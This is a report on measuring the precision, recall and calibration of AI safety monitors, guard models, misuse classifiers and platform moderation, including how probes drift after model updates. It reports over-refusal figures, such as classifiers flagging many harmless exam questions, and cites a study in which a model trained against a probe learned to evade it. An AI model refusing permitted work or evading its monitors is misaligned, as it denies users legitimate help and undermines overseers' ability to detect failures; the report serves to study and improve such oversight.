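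### Can a team trust a guard model's scores?

Guard models don't calculate a probability of harm directly, so Liu and colleagues derived one by comparing how likely each model was to produce "safe" or "unsafe" as its next word. They then checked whether these probabilities were calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher groups a model's verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by its group's size. If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 80 are right, the gap for that group is 15 points.

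All nine guard models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%, which Liu and colleagues consider poor. WildGuard had the lowest average on users' requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on AI replies, at 11.4%. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, so a team that tried to raise precision by requiring 90% confidence would remove few of their flags.

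Calibration also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68% on HarmBench. On jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so its confidence often differed greatly from its actual accuracy.

A guard model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its flags are unreliable, because ECE averages over every verdict and most live verdicts are "safe". Suppose a model correctly labels 9,900 messages safe with 99.9% confidence and flags another 100 with 85% confidence, but only ten of the flagged messages are harmful. The model's confidence in its flags is 75 percentage points too high, but flags are only 1% of the verdicts, so the ECE is below 1%. A team that plans to act on flags should check calibration among the flags alone.

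Llama-Guard 3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 60% on replies written by Llama 2 to 91% on replies written by another model, Starling. Part of that difference may come from different shares of harmful replies, but a team still can't assume that a guard model tested on one AI system will do as well on another.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the AI's replies with a blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama-Guard 3 gave the blank reply an average 63% chance of being safe after a safe request, but only 16% after an unsafe one. Its score therefore depended partly on the request, although it was meant to rate the reply. A guard model that does this will tend to flag polite refusals of harmful requests, and those flags are false positives if the policy covers only the AI's replies.

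Liu and colleagues tried three ways of correcting the scores afterwards, and none worked for every model and dataset. All the guard models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The tests from 2026 suggest that harmless requests that are hard to classify remain a problem.

### What developers publish about wrongly refused requests

Anthropic publishes more figures than most developers about its misuse classifiers, but they measure several different things.

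Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. When announcing the second version, Anthropic described this as a rise in refusals of harmless queries, which would make it a false positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives 0.38% as the refusal rate on production traffic, which would make it a flag rate. The two rates are nearly equal when almost all traffic is harmless, but neither measures precision.

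Anthropic ran the second version in shadow mode, where it flagged 0.05% of live traffic. Its false positive rate must therefore be about 0.05% or lower. As before, its precision could still be low, because real attempts to get help with such weapons may be even rarer than flagged exchanges.

A classifier can also reach a low flag rate by missing attacks. Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's system, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. This is good evidence that the system resists determined attackers, but it doesn't measure recall on real misuse.

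The false positive rate was much higher on specialist questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested the first version on chemistry questions from two published exams. It flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, but 26% of those from GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Every question was harmless, so these percentages are false positive rates. Larger classifiers produced fewer false positives at the same level of protection, so the problem may shrink as classifiers improve.

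Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with deliberately cautious classifiers and warned that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports Anthropic's figure that requests fall back to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The site rightly points out that this figure doesn't show how many of the flags were warranted.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. The effect on precision depends on which fallbacks disappeared. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the change, of which 100 were correct. If all 100 were among the 150 that remained, precision rose from 10% to 67%. If the update removed correct and wrong fallbacks in equal proportion, precision stayed at 10% and the classifier now misses 85 cases it used to catch.

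Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Part of the improvement comes from a policy change that now allows users to search for software vulnerabilities with the model.

Anthropic also uses two definitions of a false positive for this model. *Made with Fable 5.1* defines it as flagging benign content. Anthropic's technical documentation defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and adds that the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses out of caution. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests, of which 200 come from attackers, 500 are harmless but of a kind the policy blocks anyway, and 300 are harmless and allowed by the policy. Precision is 70% by the documentation's definition and 20% by the definition in *Made with Fable 5.1*.

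*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models screened 844 records of biological sequences, including toxins and harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 38%, respectively. If we count each refusal as a flag and assume that one sequence in 1,000 is a toxin, precision would be about 1.1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Sonnet 5.

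The researchers warn against the common convention of leaving refusals out of the calculation. For Opus 4.8, recall would then describe only the 24% of toxins that the model agreed to examine. Across the whole test, recall differed by a factor of about ten depending on whether refusals were counted. Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence and had no false positives on grounds of hazard, but it also flagged no toxins.

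| Published figure | What it is a share of | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% flagged by the second Constitutional Classifiers | All live traffic | Flag rate |
| 1.5% and 26% of chemistry questions flagged | Harmless questions | False positive rate |
| Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions with a fallback | All sessions | Flag rate per session |
| 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Earlier fallbacks | Change in the number of flags |
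| 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity | Earlier wrong flags | Change in the number of wrong flags |
| 6.6% and 38% of harmless sequences refused | Harmless sequences | False positive rate, if a refusal counts as a flag |

None of these figures measures precision, which someone needs to decide whether to suspend an account after a flag. A user who wants to know how often harmless requests like theirs will be refused needs the false positive rate for such requests.

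### Conversations about mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how common serious distress is in ChatGPT conversations, both as a share of users and as a share of messages. OpenAI did not publish the precision or recall of its detection system, so the last column of the table assumes 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

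| Possible sign of | Users active in a week | Messages | Precision of the assumed detector, per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 8% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 31% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | 21% |

The two columns of shares don't always measure the same thing. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

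OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote and compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It accepts some false positives to get useful recall. This is reasonable if a flag only leads ChatGPT to answer more gently or mention a helpline, but it would be much harder to defend if a flag led somebody to call the police.

Wrong flags also add up over a user's messages. If errors are independent, the assumed detector would wrongly flag about 5% of users who sent 50 ordinary messages in a week. That is more than 30 times the share of users who OpenAI estimates show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

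The estimated shares are uncertain too, because when something is this rare, a few labelling errors can multiply the estimate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods and definitions improve.

Experts don't always agree on these labels. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses from OpenAI's models and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If every case had one right answer and the clinicians erred independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. These figures concern the quality of ChatGPT's replies, but the precision of a distress detector depends on how often clinicians agree on which users are in distress, which OpenAI doesn't report.

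OpenAI tests the replies themselves on deliberately difficult conversations. In one set of more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, 92% of the new GPT-5 model's replies followed OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 27% for the previous version. That is an 89% fall in the share of bad replies, whereas OpenAI estimates a 65% fall in challenging conversations on live traffic. According to its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI built the test set around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which may partly explain the difference. This selection lowers the older model's score, so it accounts for some of the new model's lead.

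### Meta's decision to remove less

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Facebook and Instagram would use automated filters mainly for illegal content and severe violations, and would wait for someone to report less severe ones. Meta would also require more confidence before removing any content. These changes were similar to disabling imprecise rules, but on a huge scale. Zuckerberg described them as a trade-off and said, "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

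The decision follows the same logic as the break-even calculation, since lower precision is acceptable where a violation does more harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, not counting its action against large spam attacks. That would put precision between 80% and 90%, when Meta was removing millions of items a day. Meta then audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. It raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review.

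Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the total reduction at more than 75%. These are reductions in the number of mistakes, so they don't show whether precision improved. SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes anyway. According to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. That fall alone would more than halve the mistakes in this category if precision stayed the same.

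Later in 2025 Meta began to publish precision itself. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has acted on, has people label it, and calculates the share that really broke its policies. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. This method is sound and measures precision in the sense used here. However, the page's example mistakenly states that with a precision of 98% to 99%, between 9,800 and 9,900 of every 10,000 items were "incorrectly identified as violating", when that is the number correctly identified.

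| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | more than 90% | more than 87% |
| End of June 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

The first row comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the second from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Neither figure is directly comparable with the December 2024 estimate, because Meta excluded large spam attacks from that estimate and doesn't list exactly which actions the newer figures cover.

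Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted in the third quarter of 2025. That figure is close to a false positive rate, and it looks tiny because nearly all posts are acceptable. Nightingale, a journalist at *The Post Millennial*, reports more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

Those counts also show that overall precision is a poor guide to precision under any one policy. At precisions of 90% and 87%, they imply roughly 490 million removals in the quarter. If Meta was still removing about 3.4 million posts a quarter for hateful conduct, these were less than 1% of the total, and overall precision would have fallen by less than a percentage point even if all of them had been mistakes. Spam probably accounts for most of the removals, since Meta acted on 366 million pieces of it in the first quarter of 2025. Assessing the hateful-conduct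 classifier therefore requires a separate precision figure.

### What Meta's change did to recall

Nobody outside Meta can calculate recall, because that would require knowing how many violating posts stayed up. The closest published measure is prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of content views that were views of violating content. In the first quarter of 2025, prevalence stayed about the same in most categories, but the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to a spike in sharing in March.

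Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more over the following year. The fourth-quarter figure and explanation in the table come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
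| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta accepts that its effort to reduce mistakes caused part of the first rise. The later explanations may be correct, but a change in labelling makes it impossible to tell how much of the increase from 0.09% to 0.20% was real. Meta could have measured the effect of that change by having reviewers label a sample of older posts under the new procedure.

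Prevalence can also stay level while recall falls, for example if the posts that Meta misses get few views. An average over the whole platform can also hide harm to a small group. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. It found that abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before January 2025 to 78,000 in the six months after Meta's changes, and violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600.

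If people had posted the same amount of abuse in both periods, these numbers would imply a large loss of recall. A system that had missed 10% of abusive comments, for example, would now miss 32.5%. But the second period began as a new president took office, and people may have posted more abuse. The study has no comparison group, such as politicians on a platform that kept its rules, to separate the two explanations.

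Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Both claims can be true because 54,000 extra comments are far too few to affect an average over all of Facebook.

NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says* reports an early estimate by the same campaign group that the changes could add 277 million harmful posts a year. Meta's removals for hateful conduct and bullying together fell by 6.8 million between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, equivalent to about 27 million a year. This is about a tenth of the forecast, though the forecast may have covered more kinds of post.

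The evidence therefore suggests that Meta lost some recall, as Zuckerberg predicted, but doesn't show how much, or whether removing fewer posts by mistake justified the loss.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online services to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. The duty has applied to online services generally since 17 February 2024, according to the European Commission, with an exemption for most small companies.

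The article doesn't give a formula for the error rate. The monitor in this report's first example flagged 150 of 10,000 outputs, 60 of them wrongly, and missed 10 of 100 failures. Suppose users appealed and had nine of the flagged outputs restored. The monitor's owner could defend 40% (wrong flags out of all flags), 10% (missed failures out of all failures) or 6% (restored outputs out of all flags) as its error rate.

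| Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong flags ÷ acceptable outputs | 0.6% |
| All mistakes ÷ all outputs | 0.7% |
| Flags reversed on appeal ÷ all flags | 6% |
| Missed failures ÷ all failures | 10% |
| Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 40% |

Companies' early reports also differed in layout. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set out templates to make them comparable. Companies had to publish their first reports in the new format by the end of February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The largest platforms and search engines must report twice a year, and other services at least once a year.

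A shared template helps readers find each company's numbers, but the companies monitor different content. A marketplace that mostly removes counterfeit handbags has an easier task than a social network that must recognise threats in dozens of languages. Each company also judges errors against its own policy. If a company widens its policy to forbid all insults, many flags that used to be wrong now count as correct, and its reported precision rises even though the classifier hasn't changed.

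Some figures in the reports don't measure errors. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counts of automated actions can't reveal mistakes, because a system doesn't record its own removals as wrong and somebody has to judge them. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found that reports often list removals, complaints and automatic deletions without linking them. If a platform reports 5,000 complaints and 2 million removals, for example, a reader can't tell which complaints concerned automated removals.

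Outsiders also have few ways to check the numbers. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long regarded platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and she therefore considers the independent audits required by Article 37 one of the Act's most important innovations. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), which tests the consistency of Instagram's compliance data, recommends examining a platform's obligations together, since a figure that looks plausible alone may be inconsistent with the others.

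Platforms could settle most of these questions by publishing independent audit results for each category, covering both removed posts and posts that stayed up.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of errors

User appeals can reveal mistaken removals, but error rates estimated from them may be biased because the users who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. People are more likely to appeal if they believe the removal was wrong, care about the post and know how to complain.

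Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, so precision is 90%.

| | Wrongly removed | Correctly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who appeal | 200 (20%) | 450 (5%) | 650 |
| Posts restored | 180 | 18 | 198 |

Reviewers restored 198 of the 650 posts under appeal, or 30%. These restored posts were 2% of all the posts the platform removed. Both percentages are correct, but neither is the share of removals that were wrong. A critic could cite the 30% as that share and overstate it threefold, while the platform could cite the 2% and report only a fifth of it.

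Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the platform made its appeal form twice as long and half as many people appealed, it would restore about 99 posts instead of 198, and its apparent error rate would halve even though its classifier was no more accurate. When Meta reduced its removals in early 2025, it also reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts, but we would expect both after fewer removals, whether or not precision improved.

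Appeals can also mislead a team that is deciding which rules to switch off. Suppose a spam rule and a harassment rule each remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If users appeal 2% of the spam rule's wrongful removals and 40% of the harassment rule's, the team will hear about two mistakes by the spam rule and 40 by the harassment rule. The harassment rule will look 20 times worse, even though the two rules are equally precise.

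A team can still use appeals if it also audits the removals that nobody appealed. In the table above, users did not appeal 9,350 removals, and 800 of those (8.6%) were mistakes. A random audit of 400 of the 9,350 would find about 34 mistakes (8.5%), which implies about 795 in total. Adding the 198 restored posts gives about 993 wrong removals and a precision of 90%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

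The audit supplies most of that estimate, since four in five wrongly removed posts never led to an appeal. Appeals are more useful for finding out why a rule fails. If 30 people complain that a drugs policy removed their posts about prescription medicines, the team knows what to fix, even without knowing how common the mistake is. Appeals against removals can't help with recall, because the posts that the classifier missed were never removed.

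## Keeping precision estimates current as the monitored system changes

A precision estimate applies to one version of the monitored system. When a company replaces the model behind its product, the new model makes different mistakes at a different rate, so a rule can become less precise even though nobody has changed it.

### Three kinds of drift

Suppose a rule catches 90% of failures, and nine in ten of its flags are correct. The table shows what could happen to 10,000 outputs after a switch to a new model.

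| | Failures | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed failures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20 | 90% |
| Base rate halves | 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 82% |
| Half the failures the rule used to catch now escape it | 200 | 90 | 20 | 110 | 82% |
| Acceptable outputs trigger the rule three times as often | 200 | 180 | 60 | 20 | 75% |

A falling base rate of failures usually means that the new model is better. It shows up as caught and missed failures falling by the same proportion while the number of wrong flags hardly changes.

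Failures can also escape a rule because the model or its users have adapted to it. Attackers reword their requests, and a model can learn to avoid a monitor during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a model against a fixed probe, and the model's internal signals shifted in a way that evaded it. Adaptation shows up as a rise in missed failures and a fall in correct flags.

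A team that sees only the flags could mistake adaptation for improvement, because in both cases the rule raises 110 flags with a precision of 82%. To tell them apart, the team also has to audit unflagged outputs. A random audit of 400 of these would find about four missed failures if the model had adapted, and usually none if it had improved.

Finally, the pattern that a rule flags can come to indicate something different. For example, a new model may write sound code in a style that resembles a known bug. A team can detect this kind of drift by checking whether the share of acceptable outputs that the rule flags has changed. Real releases often combine all three kinds of drift, so a team should estimate each separately.

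### Updating precision for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, the team can update its estimate without auditing any flags. The likelihood ratio stays the same, so the calculation is the one that converts a benchmark result to live precision:

new odds of a correct flag = old odds × (new odds of failure / old odds of failure)

At 90% precision, the odds that a flag is correct are 9 to 1. When the base rate falls from 2% to 1%, the odds of failure fall from 2/98 to 1/99, which multiplies them by 0.495. The new odds that a flag is correct are 9 × 0.495 = 4.45 to 1, or a precision of 82%. At a base rate of 0.5%, the same rule would have a precision of 69%, and at 0.1% only 31%.

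A team that requires at least 85% precision would therefore switch this rule off because the model had improved. The rule treats each kind of output exactly as it did before, and its lift has risen from 45 to 82. Switching it off may still be right, since there are now half as many failures to catch for the same number of false alarms. But rewriting the rule would waste time, because the drop in precision doesn't come from a defect in it.

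### Estimating the base rate from flag counts

The new base rate is often unknown, but the flag rate is always available. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with the monitor in place of the judge, converts one into the other:

base rate = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, recall (r) is 90% and the false positive rate (f) is 0.204%. If the flag rate falls from 2% to 1.10%, the new base rate is (1.10 − 0.204) / (90 − 0.204), which is about 1%.

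*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this black-box shift estimation because the method uses only a classifier's outputs. Its hypothetical example is a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the detector suddenly flags 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know the true rate. With more than two categories, the method tabulates how often the classifier confuses each category with each of the others, then solves a set of linear equations.

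Lipton and colleagues list three conditions:

- Failures look the same as before, and so do acceptable outputs. Only their proportions have changed.
- Every category in the new data also appeared in the old labelled data.
- The classifier can tell the categories apart. Otherwise r − f is zero, and the formula has no answer.

A new model can easily break the first condition. Suppose the base rate stays at 2% but acceptable outputs trigger the rule three times as often, as in the last row of the table. The flag rate rises to 2.4%, and the formula counts the whole rise as extra failures. It gives a base rate of 2.4% and an updated precision of 92%, but the actual precision has fallen to 75%.

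Even when all three conditions hold, flag counts give only a rough estimate of precision if failures are rare. Suppose the team estimated f from 1,000 acceptable outputs, two of which the rule flagged. The Wilson interval for f then runs from 0.06% to 0.73%. With a flag rate of 1.1%, the base rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.2%, and precision anywhere from 34% to 95%. Flag counts can show that something has changed, but they are rarely enough to determine the new precision.

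### Probes tested on updated models

How often a model update changes the meaning of a flag depends on what the monitor reads. A text classifier gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it. A probe reads the model's internal signals, so an update can change its score even for an identical prompt.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models and retested them, unchanged, after updating the models, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Across all updates, drops of this size were most common for probes for personal data (57% of cases) and least common for probes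 for requests that a model should refuse (8%).

In a smaller check, retraining a probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information the probe needed was usually still in the model. Duan recommends retesting probes after any change to a model's weights, and shows that features known before the update can help a team decide which probes to test first.

But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can miss the changes that matter most for precision. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the false positive rate again after updating the model. None of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria, but the false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

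| Update to Mistral-7B | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC | Precision if 1% of prompts are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to its instruction-tuned version | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 | 28% → 5% |
| Instruction-tuned version 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% → about 0.06% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 | 43% → about 87% |

The last column applies the precision formula to their results. In the second update, precision doubles but the probe's recall halves, so a team tracking only precision would think the update had improved its monitor.

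Eight of the nine tests in Shire and Kim's first group went wrong, compared with three of nine in the second. The first group mostly compared raw base models with their instruction-tuned versions, a bigger change than most companies make between releases. The second covered later updates to instruction-tuned models, so it is probably the better guide to a routine release. However, the groups also differed in prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

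How much a probe's performance drops when the monitored model changes may depend on which token positions it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that, in experiments on authorship, probes transferred between base and post-trained models lost little performance when they read the tokens of the text, but lost more when they read the position where the model forms its answer.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated updates by adding small random disturbances to the internal signals that a toxicity classifier reads. Disturbances of about 2% cut its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and Duan's results suggest that they do, since the median fall after fine-tuning was about 0.04 to 0.06. The experiment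 still shows that a classifier can make many more errors with only a modest drop in confidence.

### Longer inputs and real users

The inputs can change while the model stays the same. For example, when a product starts accepting whole code repositories, its monitors have to handle far longer inputs. Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests them on long prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words).

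| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| One version of the "MultiMax" probe | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| The probe selected for further tests | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |

The attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts, so an audit of its flags would have found no errors, even though the probe missed seven attacks in eight. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts, because it scores a prompt by its most suspicious short stretch instead of averaging over the whole text.

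Thresholds set on curated test prompts can also fail on prompts from real users. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes jailbreak detectors with thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. One detector flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts worked better on another such collection, though still imperfectly.

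Detectors of AI-written text can be less or more accurate on newer models. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), the accuracy of second-generation detectors fell from about 62% to 58% on text from the newest models. But *LLMTrace* (2025) found that one detector did better on newer models, probably because its training data contained more text from models like them. A monitor's accuracy on a new model is likely to depend more on how closely the model's outputs resemble the monitor's training data than on how recent the model is.

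### Recalibrating scores

If a monitor gives scores, the team can often repair it by changing how it converts those scores into probabilities. The usual methods start from the score's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds the score implies. The data amounts in the table are rules of thumb.

| Method | What it fits | Labelled outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number, which divides every log-odds score | A few hundred |
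| Platt scaling | Two numbers, one that multiplies the log-odds and one that it adds | A few hundred, including several dozen failures |
| Isotonic regression | Any curve that never falls as the score rises | A thousand or more |

A change in the base rate adds the same amount to every log-odds score. When the base rate falls from 2% to 1%, that amount is the logarithm of 0.495, or −0.70, so a score of 90% becomes 82% and a score of 50% becomes 33%. Platt scaling can make this correction, and a team that knows the new base rate can make it without any new labels. Temperature scaling suits monitors that are too confident in both directions, but it can't correct for a new base rate because it always leaves a score of 50% at 50%. Isotonic regression can correct almost any distortion, but with few labels it also fits random noise.

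Old labels are a poor basis for any of these methods after a model update. Labelled outputs came from the old model, so scoring last year's replies with an unchanged text classifier will reproduce last year's calibration, however much the new model's replies differ. Labels on prompts stay valid for longer, because a harmless question is harmless whichever model receives it. A team can run the stored prompts through the new model and see how a probe's scores have changed.

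Shire and Kim compared how many stored harmless prompts crossed the threshold before and after each update in their first group, at every layer they tested. An alarm set to go off when that number doubled or halved detected 94% of the cases with a damaged false positive rate and did not go off in 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected 2% of the damaged cases. Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine main tests. It didn't always restore recall, which ended at 35% for the Mistral base-model update, compared with 40% before.

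Resetting a threshold on unlabelled live traffic so that the probe keeps flagging the same share is riskier. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, the harmful prompts used up the fixed quota of flags. Recall fell to 21–32%, and the false positive rate fell to 12–31% of its target.

Duan prefers to repair stale probes by translating the updated model's internal signals back into the old model's, which needs no labels. This repaired all 111 stale probes in his test, by a standard based on AUROC. But in Shire and Kim's tests, one version of this repair always left the false positive rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5, so a team that uses it should check the threshold afterwards.

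*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a way to keep thresholds stable when the monitor changes. Each time developers retrain a security classifier, they recalibrate its scores on harmless examples, so that a given score always corresponds to the same false positive rate. A system could block at the score for a 0.1% false positive rate, alert at the score for 1%, and keep both thresholds through every release. This works best if harmless traffic changes slowly, as the paper says it does in security. Precision can still change, because the method doesn't hold recall or the base rate constant.

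### Checking continuously

Some drift happens between releases, so a team also needs to check precision routinely, most simply by auditing the same number of random flags every week. Suppose a rule's precision is 90% and the team wants to detect a fall to 75%. With 40 audits a week, the team could raise an alarm whenever eight or more flags are wrong. That would catch the fall in a given week 82% of the time, and raise a false alarm in 4% of weeks if precision were still 90%.

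If each weekly audit has a 4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over a year is about 89%. Raising the limit to ten wrong flags would cut the yearly chance to 23%, but the audit would then catch the fall in precision in only 56% of weeks.

A control chart, a method from factory quality control, makes better use of the same audits by carrying evidence over from one week to the next. One type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, keeps a running score:

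1. Start at zero.
2. Add 5 for each wrong flag and subtract 1 for each correct one.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 22.

The points for each audited flag reflect how strongly it suggests that precision is 75% rather than 90%. A wrong flag is 2.5 times as likely at 75% precision as at 90%, while a correct flag is 0.83 times as likely. The logarithms of these two numbers are in a ratio of about 5 to −1, so a wrong flag adds 5 points and a correct flag subtracts 1. At 90% precision the score loses an average of 0.4 points per audit and so stays near zero, while at 75% it gains an average of 0.5.

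| Method | Average audits between false alarms | Average audits to detect a fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Eight or more wrong in a weekly 40 | about 950 | 49 |
| CUSUM chart with a limit of 22 | about 1,000 | 37 |

At ten audits a week, the chart would detect the fall in about four weeks and raise a false alarm about once every two years. Smaller falls take much longer to detect. A single audit would need about 250 flags, instead of about 40, to tell 85% precision from 90% with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

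The chart will still raise a false alarm eventually. To limit the chance of ever raising one, the team can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value. The team can then look at the data after every audit and stop whenever it likes, whereas the 95% probability for an ordinary interval applies to only one look.

The team starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that precision is below 90%. Each wrong flag multiplies its money by 2.5, and each correct flag multiplies it by 0.83. If precision is 90%, the bet is fair, and the chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long the team keeps betting. If precision is 75% from the start, the team reaches $20 after about 37 audits on average. To get a confidence sequence, the team makes similar bets against every possible value of precision and keeps the values it hasn't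 ruled out.

The guarantee makes later drops in precision slower to detect. After 100 audits at 90% precision, the team would typically have less than a tenth of a cent left. If precision then fell to 75%, it would need about 115 more audits to reach $20. A CUSUM chart avoids this by resetting to zero, but the resets also prevent it from offering the same guarantee. Other methods are designed to detect later changes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes one whose expected delay is shorter for larger changes.

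Tracking the monitor's scores takes less work because it requires no labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared recent scores with a stored reference sample and detected 87% of artificial changes in traffic, after about 40 prompts on average. But the changed traffic was mostly harmful and the reference traffic was harmless, so the test shows that the method can detect a change in prompts but not whether it can detect a loss of accuracy. False alarms were also 5.4 times as common on varied traffic like that of a real service, unless Leong recalibrated the method on such traffic.

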